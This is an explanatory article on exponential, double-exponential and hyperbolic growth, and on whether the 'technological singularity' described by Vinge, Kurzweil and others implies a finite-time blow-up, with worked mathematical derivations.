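# Exponential growth and the idea of a singularity in human affairs

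## What does "singularity" mean, and who applied it to history?

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function has no ordinary value, often because its values grow without limit near that point. Since the 1950s, mathematicians, novelists and engineers have used the same word for a moment in human history, usually one at which technology changes so fast, or machines become so capable, that life as people know it ends. Few of the people who made the term popular believed that anything in human affairs could become infinite on a particular date, although the word suggests it. The best known of them, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, has rejected that idea in print since 2005.

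### Growth rates and doubling times

A savings account that holds 1,000 dollars and earns 10 dollars in a year has a relative growth rate of 1% a year. The relative growth rate is the change per unit of time divided by the current size. If the rate stays at 1%, the yearly gain rises because the bank pays 1% on a larger balance each time. Growth at a constant relative rate is called exponential growth. It can be slow, though people often use the phrase for anything that grows fast. The account takes about 70 years to double, as the computer scientist Ed Felten works out in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). An economy that grows by 3% a year doubles in about 23 years.

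Those figures are doubling times: the time a quantity takes to double at its current pace. With a starting size x₀ and a yearly rate g, exponential growth follows

x(t) = x₀(1 + g)^t

and the doubling time comes out as ln 2 / ln(1 + g), where ln is the natural logarithm. Neither the starting size nor the date appears in that expression, so every doubling takes exactly as long as the one before.

Computing is a much faster case. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report on AI beyond human level written mostly at Google DeepMind, estimates that "effective compute" grows about tenfold a year, counting better chips, larger budgets and more efficient algorithms. At that rate, it doubles in under four months and would grow ten-billion-fold in ten years. A thousand years of such growth would multiply it by a one followed by a thousand zeros. That is absurd as a forecast,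 but the total would still be finite.

### A function that passes every limit

The usual example of a singularity is the function y = 1/x near zero, which Kurzweil (2005) uses to explain the word in *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*. When x is 0.1, y is 10, and when x is 0.001, y is 1,000. For any positive number M, however large, y is greater than M when x is between 0 and 1/M. This is what it means here to say that y "goes to infinity" as x approaches zero. The function never reaches infinity, and it has no value at x = 0 because division by zero is undefined.

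To apply this to history, let x be the time left until some date t*, so that the quantity is 1/(t* - t). Suppose t* is the start of the year 2100. Between 2000 and 2050 the time left halves, so the quantity doubles. It doubles again by 2075, and again by the middle of 2087. The doublings take 50, 25, 12.5 years and so on, so infinitely many of them fit into one century. Such a quantity has a finite-time singularity, meaning that it exceeds every finite value before a certain date. That date, here t*, is called the blow-up date. Growth in proportion to 1/(t* - t), or to a power of it, is called hyperbolic growth.

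Felten points out that super-exponential growth, in which the relative growth rate rises without limit, need not produce a singularity. A singularity occurs only if the doubling times shrink to zero by a fixed date.

### Ulam, Vinge and Kurzweil

Later authors trace the historical use of "singularity" to *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958), a memorial to one of the twentieth century's leading mathematicians by a friend of 25 years. While discussing von Neumann's fear that civilisation might stop valuing abstract science, Ulam recalls one conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology and changes in the mode of human life". Ulam writes that these gave the appearance of "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs in their familiar form could not go on.

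Ulam records only this one sentence. He gives no date, growing quantity or equation, does not mention thinking machines, and does not make clear which of the two friends chose the word. In complex analysis, the study of functions of complex numbers, "essential singularity" is a technical term that does not apply to 1/x, which simply becomes large near zero. A function with an essential singularity at zero, such as e^(1/x), comes as close as you like to every complex number in any neighbourhood of zero, however small. Taken literally, then, the phrase would describe a point where all regularity breaks down and would have little to do with growth to infinity. Both men knew the term and perhaps meant it, but "essential" may just have meant "fundamental", and one remembered sentence cannot settle the matter. On the next page Ulam jokes that von Neumann's knowledge of history gave his forecasts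 "a sort of analytic continuation", the mathematician's name for extending a function beyond the region where it is known. Singularities get in the way of such extensions, so it seems natural to me to read the phrase as being about prediction.

The idea that machines could surpass their makers arose separately. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could build a more intelligent one. He called the result an "intelligence explosion".

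Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University, applied the word to intelligent machines. Vinge recalled in 2001 having first said "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. The first printed use was a January 1983 column in the magazine *Omni*, which Vinge lists in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as "My first in-print fling at the Singularity." The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes the column's central passage under *Singularity*. Vinge writes that people will soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history will then reach "a kind of singularity", as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. Vinge's evidence was that science-fiction writers who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead had to put a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible.

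Ten years later, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. It might come from computers, networks, close links between people and computers, or biology. He described the singularity as the point at which "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Von Neumann, he noted, seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress, whereas for Vinge superhuman intellect was the essence of the singularity. No quantity becomes infinite in the paper. Vinge does write of "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control", but an exponential stays finite at every date.

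Kurzweil shifted the emphasis from minds to growth curves. His 2005 book describes the Singularity as "a future period during which the pace of technological change will be so rapid" that human life changes irreversibly, and people merge with their technology along the way. Kurzweil credits von Neumann with the insight that progress is exponential, but Ulam's sentence doesn't support that specific a claim, because "ever accelerating" fits many kinds of curve. Kurzweil also reports "double" exponential growth in some technologies, where the relative growth rate itself grows exponentially. This is faster than exponential growth, but it is also finite on every date.

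Kurzweil says explicitly that the growth rates "remain finite, although extraordinarily large", and the epilogue of *The Singularity Is Near* gives a ceiling of about 10^90 calculations per second for the whole universe. In a 2006 reply to the writer Kevin Kelly, *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil explained that the metaphor refers to the event horizon of a black hole, from inside which no signal reaches a distant observer, and that "discussions of infinity are not relevant". The 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, repeats the disclaimer and still dates the singularity to around 2045.

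That date, 2045, depends on a guess about computing power, so it is not a blow-up date. The research group AI Impacts reconstructed the argument in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. Kurzweil extrapolates the growth of computer hardware and guesses how much computation it would take to disrupt society on a large scale. The curve crosses that level in roughly 2045. If computing power doubles every year, a threshold a thousand times higher delays the Singularity by about ten years. A true blow-up date would not change with the threshold, because the quantity passes every threshold before that date.

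### Three claims under one name

People now use "singularity" for three claims: that some quantity becomes infinite on a particular date, that forecasting fails beyond some point, and that machines surpass human intelligence. Any one can be true without the other two.

For infinity alone, follow a flash of light through a perfect lens. Ray optics, which treats light as straight lines, has all the rays meet in a single point, so the calculated brightness passes every limit as the flash nears the focus. The moment is exact. No machine outthinks anybody, and the same calculation gives perfectly good values on the far side, where the rays spread out again. (The forecast of an infinite world population that Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues made in 1960 needed no clever machines either.)

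Forecasting can fail without any quantity becoming infinite, as it does with the weather. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a given afternoon three months from now, because small errors in today's measurements grow until the forecast is useless. Meteorologists have a prediction horizon, a point beyond which present knowledge gives no useful forecast, and the temperature stays finite on both sides of it.

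Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity*, a survey from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, includes a simple model in which machines surpass humans without accelerating growth. Human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises along a straight line. For example, if humans are at 100 and machines start at 10 and gain 2 points a year, the machines draw level after 45 years and keep rising at the same pace. By then their relative growth rate has fallen from 20% to 2% a year, and extending the line gives their level in any later year.

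A defender of Vinge could reply that people want to foresee what the machines will do, not a score. Yudkowsky (2007) states the strong form of this position using the chess computer Deep Blue: to know where it would move, you would have to play as well as it did. That is true, but a weak player who cannot predict any of its moves can still predict that it will win. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a related point in *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, a 1998 collection of responses. If the builders of a superintelligence succeed in giving it their own values, then a guess about those values is also a guess about the future. Bostrom added that people who really believed in total unpredictability would have no reason to try to steer events, since they could not anticipate the results of any action. In the same collection, the economist Robin Hanson expected the usual "fog of possibilities"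 rather than an opaque wall, and noted that Vinge described what lay beyond the singularity after declaring it unknowable.

An author can still argue that one of the three would cause another. Good argues that clever machines would lead to very fast progress, and he may be right. But his argument needs premises about how hard the next improvement is, and these are not part of the meaning of "singularity". The claims can also conflict. Yudkowsky observes that anyone who extends today's computing trends to 2099 denies both that the future is unpredictable and that smarter minds would speed up the trend. Kurzweil comes close to this in his epilogue, where he asks how anyone today could imagine the civilisation of 2099 but gives its computing power as 10^60 calculations per second.

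### Who believes in the infinite version?

Sandberg collected nine meanings of "technological singularity" from the literature.

| Meaning | Content | Proponents Sandberg names |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Exponential or faster growth of technology | Kurzweil, John Smart |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the making of better technology | Gary Flake |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a feedback loop | Good, Yudkowsky |
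| Superintelligence | Minds smarter than human ones appear | Singularity Institute |
| Prediction horizon | The future becomes impossible to predict | Vinge |
| Phase transition | Life or society shifts to a new form of organisation | Teilhard de Chardin, Valentin Turchin, Francis Heylighen |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection ends in a crisis | Didier Sornette, Geoffrey West |
| Inflexion point | Growth stops speeding up and starts to slow | Theodore Modis, the Extropian FAQ |
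| Infinite progress | The rate of progress goes to infinity in finite time | "Few, if any" |

Only the last row requires a singularity in the mathematical sense, and Sandberg can think of only one possible believer, the physicist Frank Tipler, who placed an infinite amount of information at the final moment of a collapsing universe. Sandberg complains that the name has led critics to assume a mathematical infinity and dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. That complaint is fair with regard to the advocates, but several of the growth models in the same survey do have a finite-time singularity in their equations.

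The loose usage has since become standard. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote to their June 2026 report that only hyperbolic growth leads to an actual singularity, but that people now use "Singularity" for the outcome of any rapid AI take-off, including exponential ones. (The footnote's definition is slightly too narrow, because the function -ln(t* - t) also grows without bound as t approaches t* and is not hyperbolic.) In the main text they trace the possibility of hyperbolic growth through AI self-improvement to Ray Solomonoff in 1985, and they write that it led Kurzweil to devote two books to the Singularity, though Kurzweil insists in both books that nothing becomes infinite.

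## Can exponential growth reach infinity on some date?

No. A quantity that grows exponentially is finite on every date, however distant, and the proof is short.

Let x be the size of the quantity at time t, and let k be its relative growth rate from instant to instant. Exponential growth means that

dx/dt = kx

where dx/dt is the speed at which x changes. To solve this, take the product x·e^(-kt). Its rate of change is e^(-kt)(dx/dt - kx), and the equation makes the bracket zero. The product therefore stays at its starting value x₀, which gives

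x(t) = x₀e^(kt)

This is the savings-account formula x₀(1 + g)^t in another notation, with k = ln(1 + g). The balance after n years is x₀ multiplied n times by 1 + g. Multiplying a finite number by another finite number finitely many times gives a finite result, so the balance is finite on any date.

Mathematicians call exponential growth "unbounded", meaning only that it has no ceiling. The quantity x passes any level M at time t = ln(M/x₀)/k. At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes 349 years, a millionfold increase 698 and a billionfold increase 1,046, and each further factor of a thousand takes another 349 years. A finite-time singularity would require a single date by which x had passed every level, and exponential growth has no such date.

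Exponential growth is a borderline case, though. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), the roboticist Hans Moravec solved dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n), in which the growth rate rises slightly faster than in proportion to size. The solution, (n/(n - t))^n, goes to infinity at t = n. As n increases, the equation's exponent approaches 1, the curve approaches e^t, and the date at which it reaches infinity moves later without limit.

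### Double exponentials

Kurzweil believes computing has grown faster than exponentially. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he plotted 49 calculators and computers by speed per $1,000. Speed for a given price doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He read this as a double exponential, a curve such as 2^(2^t).

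These curves also stay finite on every date. At any time t, the inner exponential 2^t is a finite number, and 2 raised to a finite number is finite. With t in years, the quantity starts at 2 and reaches 65,536 after four years and about 10^77 after eight. Adding a third or fourth exponential doesn't change this, because each one turns a finite number into another finite number.

The doubling times of 2^(2^t) shrink towards zero, but too slowly for infinitely many of them to fit before a fixed date. The first doubling takes a year, the second about seven months and the third about five. The first n doublings take log₂(n + 1) years, so a thousand take about ten years and a million about twenty, and the total grows without limit.

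Such growth needs a feedback only slightly stronger than the one behind an ordinary exponential, such as dx/dt = x·ln x. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper on AI systems that help to build better AI systems, suggests that this equation could arise if x is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of the number of colleagues. Kurzweil had argued similarly, in an earlier discussion with Moravec and Vinge that Sandberg quotes, that a network with n users is worth n·log n because it is worth about log n to each user.

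Kurzweil partly assumed that technology follows a curve of this kind. In his model, the resources available for computing rise along a fixed exponential, whatever happens to knowledge. Sandberg sees no reason for this, since more knowledge ought to make the economy richer, and says that any such feedback would give the model a finite-time singularity. That is true of feedback in proportion to knowledge, or to any positive power of it. But if resources rose only with the logarithm of knowledge, the result would be another double exponential, as an equation elsewhere in Sandberg's survey shows. According to *singularity as phase transition* (2011), a blog essay, Kurzweil derived formulas with such a singularity in the appendix to his 2005 book and set them aside because he found it "hard to imagine infinite knowledge" in a world of finite matter and energy. That is a sensible reason to distrust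 the formulas near the date when they reach infinity, but it doesn't show that growth is exponential before then.

Even careful readers mix up the two kinds of growth. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that the world would make twenty years of progress, at the pace of the year 2000, in the next fourteen years, and then "do the same again in only seven years". The historian Michael Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, an online appendix to a book, kept halving the intervals to get 14, 7, 3.5, 1.75 and so on. By the fifteenth step, about 28 years after the start, two decades of progress take less than eight hours. Bess attributes this absurd result to "the nature of exponential trends", but these halving intervals never add up to more than 28 years, so the series has a blow-up date. Under Kurzweil's stated assumption that the pace doubles every decade, the successive intervals are about 12.5,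 6.6, 4.5, 3.4 and 2.8 years. The fifteenth takes around eleven months and ends 44 years after the start. The total time keeps growing without limit as more intervals are added, so this series has no blow-up date.

### The missing knee

Kurzweil's book also says that technology is reaching the "knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable and soon afterwards explosive. An exponential has no such place. Start the clock s years later and the formula becomes

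x₀e^(k(t+s)) = e^(ks) · x₀e^(kt)

which is the old curve multiplied by a constant. Someone who slides the curve along the time axis could get the same picture by relabelling the vertical axis, so no date on it differs in kind from any other.

The bend that people see in an exponential curve comes from the way the chart is drawn. If a chart with ordinary axes shows ten doublings, with the final value at the top, the curve is only an eighth of the way up after seven doublings and climbs the rest in the last three. For an economy that grows by 2% a year, a chart from 1676 to 2026 therefore seems to turn upwards around 1921. If the chart runs to 2376 instead, the turn moves to about 2271, and everything before 2026 looks flat. On a logarithmic vertical axis, where each equal step up multiplies the value by the same factor, the curve is a straight line.

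The drawn curve has a point where it bends most sharply, but its position depends on the units. Drawing the 2% economy in cents instead of dollars, with the same scale on the axes, moves that point 233 years earlier. *why every moment looks like a turning point in exponential growth*, a blog post, criticizes charts that mark the present as the moment when slow growth becomes fast. Every data point in such a chart can be accurate, but a chart drawn a century earlier would have marked its own present as the turning point too.

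Kurzweil has a partial defence of the knee in his parable of a lake whose owner sees lily pads on less than 1% of the water and goes on holiday. Seven doublings later, the pads cover the lake and the fish are dead. Those weeks are special only because the lake has a fixed size. Kurzweil made the same point about the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. When it grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, it interested a few thousand scientists. Ten years later, the network grew from 10 million nodes to 80 million. The two increases look identical on a logarithmic chart, but the second had a far larger effect on the world. He accepts that "an exponential looks the same everywhere". A forecast of a knee is therefore a forecast that some quantity will cross a threshold, and the forecaster ought to say what that threshold is.

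Unlike an ordinary exponential, a double exponential has a relative growth rate that rises over time, so an observer could in principle tell early dates from late ones by measuring that rate.

### Charts that end today

The chart "Countdown to Singularity" in Kurzweil's 2005 book plots milestones of evolution and technology on logarithmic axes, with how long ago each one happened on one axis and the time until the next on the other. The points fall close to a straight line, from the two billion years between the origin of life and complex cells to the fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web.

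The blogger Kevin Drum noticed that the points stopped about thirty years before the book came out. In *The Singularity* (2005), a post for Washington Monthly, Drum continued the line to the previous month and found that inventions of that importance should by then have been arriving about a week apart. They weren't. The writer Kevin Kelly took up the point in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay in the online book The Technium. Kelly argued that Benjamin Franklin, drawing the same chart in 1800, would have found the singularity due in 1800. (Franklin had died in 1790, but the argument does not depend on that.)

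To see why, suppose that the wait after each event is half the time between that event and the present. If the first event happened 1,000 years ago, the next ones happened 500, 250 and 125 years ago, and so on, getting closer together towards the present. A straight line of this kind means that the wait after an event is proportional to how long ago the event happened. Taken literally, the line describes hyperbolic rather than exponential growth, and that growth reaches infinity on the day the author drew the chart.

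Kelly goes too far in saying that any graph on such axes shows a singularity at the present. If one important event had happened every century since the beginning of time, the line would be flat. Exponential growth, which Kelly thinks the line represents, would give a curve. But his Franklin example is good. Counting back from 1800 instead of 2005 changes the age of anything more than 10,000 years old by about 2% at most, too little to see on the chart. Franklin's version would therefore have matched Kurzweil's from the origin of life to the invention of farming. Franklin would have filled the last stretch with the inventions of his own century, since people remember more of the recent past and think more of it important.

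In his book, Kurzweil responds to the charge of selective memory by combining fifteen lists of key events, from sources such as the Encyclopaedia Britannica and the American Museum of Natural History, which all show the same acceleration. This weakens the suspicion that he picked the events to suit himself, but it doesn't answer Kelly's objection, because all the compilers looked back from roughly the same date. It is also unclear from the events what kind of curve they lie on. Sandberg reports that the physicist Theodore Modis, who collected many of them, fitted a curve that levels off. Kurzweil took the same data to show a rate of change that doubles every decade.

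Kurzweil agrees with the critics that the line should not be extended. He told Drum by email, and repeated to Kelly, that nobody can extend a chart with a logarithmic time axis, because such an axis cannot go into the future. A trend can be extended only on an ordinary time axis, and only after checking that the technology won't run into a limit. He says the chart's only purpose is to show that change has accelerated in the past. That is a fair use of it, but the title is then wrong, because a chart whose time axis stops at the present cannot count down to 2045.

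### Is very fast change enough?

Felten's objection is simpler than Kelly's. If machine intelligence improves by a constant percentage each year, the proof above rules out a singularity. Felten also says he knows of no theoretical basis for expecting faster improvement. That claim is harder to accept, because several growth models in Sandberg's survey provide such a basis.

In a second post for Princeton's CITP, Felten asks whether exponential growth would at least feel like an explosion. A savings account that pays 1% grows exponentially but never makes its owner suddenly rich. Computing power, growing at 60% a year, had increased about ten-billion-fold by the time he wrote in January 2018, and in Felten's view this had not changed the basic nature of human existence. He thinks each doubling of computing power adds less to what people care about. He gives the example of chess, where computers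 and programs had improved exponentially for more than thirty years while the ratings of the best programs had risen almost linearly. If designing better machines is like chess, the intelligence of self-improving machines would grow only a little faster than linearly.

The weak point in Felten's argument is the rating scale. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%, or odds of about 1.8 to 1, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.8. Steady gains in rating are therefore exponential gains in the odds against a fixed opponent. Felten calls the rating the natural measure of skill, and it may be for comparing players, but the choice of scale determines whether progress looks linear or exponential. He is still right that we can infer little about one quantity from exponential growth in another until someone shows how the two are connected.

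Kurzweil's best reply to all of this is his usual disclaimer that he predicts no infinity, only change too fast for unaided humans to follow. In the 2001 essay, he writes that growth will "appear to explode into infinity", but only from the limited perspective of people living now. He asks the reader to imagine a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thinking a thousand times faster, for whom one year would be like a millennium. The mathematics doesn't rule out change too fast to follow. If people can absorb only so much change a year, and the amount of change grows exponentially, it will pass that limit on some date. If the pace doubles every decade, it will be ten times the limit about 33 years later.

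The word "singularity" adds vividness and puts the emphasis on human understanding, where Kurzweil wants it. It also suggests two things that his curves do not support, a date fixed by the curve and a sudden break. Like 2045, the date on which change becomes too fast depends on where the threshold lies, and a person with a faster mind would reach it later. In the 2024 book Kurzweil expects people to enhance their own minds quickly enough to adapt as the change happens, so those who do may never lose track. As for a break, he describes the Singularity as the "nearly vertical phase" of exponential growth, but a different choice of axis makes the same phase slope gently. He agreed with Kelly in 2006 that the Singularity "is not a discrete event". The claim would be clearer without the word: at some point, technology will change faster than unenhanced people can keep up with. That could well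 be true, and it would matter a great deal.

### Running out of atoms

Exponential growth is finite on every date, but it can still become physically impossible. Holden Karnofsky, a writer and co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gives an example in *This Can't Go On* (2021). If the world economy grows by 2% a year for 8,200 years, it will be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. To count the atoms in our galaxy, Karnofsky takes a high estimate of its mass, 4.5 trillion suns, and treats all of it as hydrogen, the lightest atom. That gives about 5 × 10^69 atoms, so each would have to support some six economies the size of today's. Atoms in other galaxies would be out of reach, because light travels only 8,200 light-years in that time and the mass in our own galaxy extends to about 129,000 light-years.

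The economist Robin Hanson had made a similar calculation with faster growth. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* quotes his calculation that an economy doubling every fifteen years would grow by a factor of 10^200 in ten thousand years. Energy may run out sooner than atoms. Karnofsky cites an estimate that energy use growing by 2.3% a year would match the output of all the stars in the galaxy combined within 2,500 years.

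Errors in the inputs hardly matter. Ten times as many atoms would allow 116 more years of 2% growth, and a second galaxy would allow 35. Expanding into space wouldn't sustain this growth either. Nothing travels faster than light, so the volume anyone can reach in time t grows at most in proportion to t³, as Sandberg notes. Between years 1,000 and 2,000 of expansion, that volume increases eightfold, while an economy growing at 2% a year increases about 400-million-fold.

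The serious objection is that economic value is not made of atoms. A better song needs no more matter than a worse one, and some of Karnofsky's readers replied that creativity could raise the quality of life for ever without using more material. Karnofsky answered them in a follow-up post, *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*. Sandberg also thinks that growth in knowledge, culture or "pure value" is less obviously limited. But knowledge has to be stored, and Sandberg gives a physical limit of roughly 10^43 bits for a one-kilogram object one metre in size. At that limit per kilogram, Karnofsky's galaxy could hold about 10^86 bits. A library that began with a single bit and grew by 2% a year would reach that size in ten thousand years. This argument does not apply to value that depends on neither matter nor stored information, but it is hard to say what 10^70 times as much of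 that value would be.

Most exponential growth runs into ordinary shortages long before it reaches such limits. Bess's example is a nuclear chain reaction, in which each split atom sets off two more until the fuel is gone or has blown itself apart. He writes that the doubling continues for many hundreds of cycles, but about 81 doublings from a single atom would split all of the roughly 2.6 × 10^24 atoms in a kilogram of uranium-235.

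The usual model of growth towards a limit is the logistic equation, dx/dt = r(K - x)x, where K is the ceiling and r sets the speed. When x is tiny, the relative growth rate is almost exactly rK, so growth is nearly exponential. Suppose that early rate is 2% a year. When x reaches a hundredth of the ceiling, the rate has fallen only to 1.98%, a difference too small for economic statistics to detect. From there, x takes about 230 years to reach half the ceiling.

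The equation dx/dt = kx has no term for the carrying capacity, K, so it yields a size for the year 10,000 as readily as for next year. A model with a finite-time singularity must fail before its blow-up date, so its user knows the latest date by which to stop trusting it. An exponential model has no blow-up date, so its user has to work out such a date from physical limits, such as the number of atoms or the size of the lake.

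## What kind of growth reaches infinity in finite time?

A finite-time singularity usually comes from feedback slightly stronger than that of exponential growth, so that when the quantity doubles, it grows more than twice as fast.

Suppose two quantities start at 1 and at first grow by 2% a year. One grows exponentially, keeping that rate forever, so dx/dt = 0.02x and its size after t years is e^(0.02t). The other grows hyperbolically. Its relative growth rate rises in proportion to its size, to 4% a year when it reaches 2 and 20% when it reaches 10, so dx/dt = 0.02x² and its size after t years is 1/(1 - t/50).

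| Year | Exponential | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 20 | 1.49 | 1.67 |
| 40 | 2.23 | 5 |
| 49 | 2.66 | 50 |
| 50 | 2.72 | no value |

After ten years the two curves are only about 2% apart. The exponential doubles every 34.7 years, so by year 50 it has doubled only once. The hyperbola first doubles in 25 years, then in 12.5, then in 6.25, with each doubling taking half of the time that remains. These times add up to 50 years, so infinitely many doublings fit before year 50. After twenty doublings the hyperbola has passed a million times its starting value and 25 minutes remain; after thirty it has passed a billion times that value and about a second and a half remains.

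The formula gives -5 for year 60, but this value is not a forecast. The solution that started at 1 reaches infinity in year 50 and ends there, and the equation gives no way to continue it to a negative number.

### Powers above 1

Both quantities follow the power law dx/dt = kx^r, with r = 1 for the exponential and r = 2 for the hyperbola. The relative growth rate is kx^(r-1), so it falls as x grows if r is below 1, stays constant if r is 1, and rises if r is above 1.

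To solve the equation when r is not 1, look at x^(1-r) instead of x. By the chain rule, its rate of change is (1 - r)x^(-r) · dx/dt, which equals (1 - r)k. That is a constant, so x^(1-r) moves along a straight line:

x^(1-r) = x₀^(1-r) + (1 - r)kt

If r is below 1, the line slopes upwards for ever and x grows as a power of time, t^(1/(1-r)). When r = 0, x grows by equal amounts in equal times, and when r = 1/2, it grows like t². When r = 0.999, x grows like t^1000, but every growing exponential still overtakes it eventually.

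If r is above 1, the line slopes downwards. Now x^(1-r) is the same as 1/x^(r-1), so when the line hits zero, x has passed every finite value. It hits zero at

t* = 1/((r - 1)k x₀^(r-1))

and until then the solution is

x(t) = x₀/(1 - t/t*)^(1/(r-1))

Aghion, Jones and Jones derive the same date, with k = 1, in their work on AI and economic growth. In terms of the starting growth rate, g = kx₀^(r-1), the formula simplifies to t* = 1/((r - 1)g). A quantity that starts growing at 2% a year reaches infinity after 25 years if r is 3, after 50 if r is 2, after 500 if r is 1.1 and after 5,000 if r is 1.01. Any value of r above 1 gives a finite date, though it may be too remote to matter.

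Kurzweil set aside the same equation, without the constant k, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book. He adds that a higher exponent brings the singularity closer. That is true if the starting growth rate stays the same, but not always in his version. A quantity that starts at 0.1 blows up at time 10 under dx/dt = x² and at time 50 under dx/dt = x³, because cubing a small number makes it smaller than squaring it does. Whether the rule holds therefore depends on the units in which he measures knowledge.

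The starting value also matters. If the hyperbolic quantity starts at 2 instead of 1, it is already growing at 4% a year and blows up in year 25. Mathematicians call a singularity "movable" when its date depends on the starting value, as *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) explains. *Movable algebraic singularities of second-order ordinary differential equations* (2008) notes that linear equations, in which x appears only to the first power, have no movable singularities. Their solutions can still blow up, but only on a date already in the equation. For instance, dx/dt = x/(50 - t) also gives the hyperbola 1/(1 - t/50) when x starts at 1, but it blows up in year 50 from any positive start. So a curve with a blow-up date doesn't by itself show that feedback produced the date.

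### Adding up the time

Real feedback need not follow a power of x. Suppose only that dx/dt = f(x), where f is some positive function. At size x the quantity climbs at speed f(x), so a short stretch of length dx takes a time dx/f(x). The time needed for the whole climb is the sum over all the stretches:

t* = ∫ dx/f(x), taken from x₀ to infinity

The quantity reaches infinity at t* if this integral is finite, and otherwise stays finite on every date. The exponential takes 50·ln X years to reach size X, a time that grows without limit as X does. The hyperbola takes 50(1 - 1/X) years, which never exceeds 50.

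*An Osgood's criterion for a semilinear stochastic differential equation* (2014) credits this condition to the mathematician William Osgood. Ichida (2026), in *Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations*, states that for any positive f without infinitely steep stretches, growth reaches infinity in finite time exactly when the condition holds. The philosopher Toby Ord calls it the blow-up condition and explains it in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* in terms of how long each small gain in height takes.

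Whether the integral is finite depends on how f behaves at sizes beyond any the quantity has yet reached, because growing from one finite size to another always takes a finite time. A quantity that has grown hyperbolically up to a trillion could then slow to 2% a year and never reach infinity, while one that has grown at 2% a year up to a trillion could then turn hyperbolic and reach infinity in finite time.

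Reaching infinity also requires f to stay positive at every size along the way. Multiplying the hyperbola's speed by (1 - x/1,000,000), for example, stops growth at a million. At size 1,000 this factor reduces the speed by a tenth of a percent. The quantity reaches half a million about five hours after the date on which the pure hyperbola would have become infinite, and then levels off.

Often nobody knows f exactly, but a bound on it may be enough. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) applies such bounds to AI systems that improve themselves. If capability I grows at a rate of at least aI^p, with p above 1, it reaches infinity no later than I(0)^(1-p)/(a(p - 1)), the date for growth at exactly aI^p. If it grows at a rate of at most aI^p, with p at or below 1, it does not reach infinity in finite time.

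A bound of this kind also shows what happens when two quantities each speed up the other's growth. Aghion and colleagues consider an economy in which machines do all the research. New ideas A arrive at a rate K·A^φ, where K is the stock of machines and φ measures how much existing ideas help to find new ones. With suitable units and no wear on the machines, K increases at a rate A. If φ is 1/2, ideas would grow only like t² with K fixed, and machines would grow linearly with A fixed. When both can grow, they reach infinity in finite time. The product of their relative growth rates is A^φ. The economists argue that ideas come to grow faster than machines, and the larger of two positive numbers is at least the square root of their product. So the relative growth rate of ideas exceeds A^(φ/2), which means that dA/dt exceeds A^(1+φ/2), a power above 1. Any φ above zero is enough. A model can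 therefore have a singularity even if none of its equations would produce one alone, so the equations have to be analyzed together.

Some authors use "finite-time singularity" more broadly. Jafari and colleagues also count cases in which a quantity stays finite but its speed becomes infinite. Ichida gives the example dx/dt = 1/(1 - x) and calls this behavior "quenching". Starting from zero, the solution is x = 1 - √(1 - 2t), which reaches 1 at time 1/2 with infinite speed. A reader who meets the phrase therefore has to check which quantity diverges.

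### Between exponential and singular growth

*Numerical integration of blow-up problems on the basis of non-local transformations* (2017) gives two quick tests that avoid the integral. For a blow-up, f(x)/x has to go to infinity, which means that the relative growth rate rises without limit. And a blow-up is certain if f(x) grows at least as fast as some fixed power of x above 1. (The first test needs a small repair. If f is x² except for narrower and narrower dips down to x, the relative growth rate keeps falling back to the same value, but the dips can be so brief that the quantity still blows up.)

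The two tests leave a gap for functions that grow faster than x but slower than x raised to any power above 1. No power law falls in this gap, so every power law that gives super-exponential growth also gives a singularity. Ord uses f = x·ln x to show that super-exponential growth does not always lead to a singularity. Its relative growth rate, ln x, rises without limit, but the solution, x₀^(e^t), is a double exponential like Kurzweil's and has no singularity.

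When the growth rate f is x ln x, adding up the doubling times shows why x never reaches infinity. By the nth doubling from 1, ln x has risen to about 0.7n, so the doubling takes a time roughly proportional to 1/n. The series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... has no finite total, because 1/3 + 1/4 is more than a half, and so are the next four terms together, the next eight, and so on. When f is x(ln x)², the nth doubling takes a time roughly proportional to 1/n². The series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... adds up to about 1.64, so x reaches infinity in finite time.

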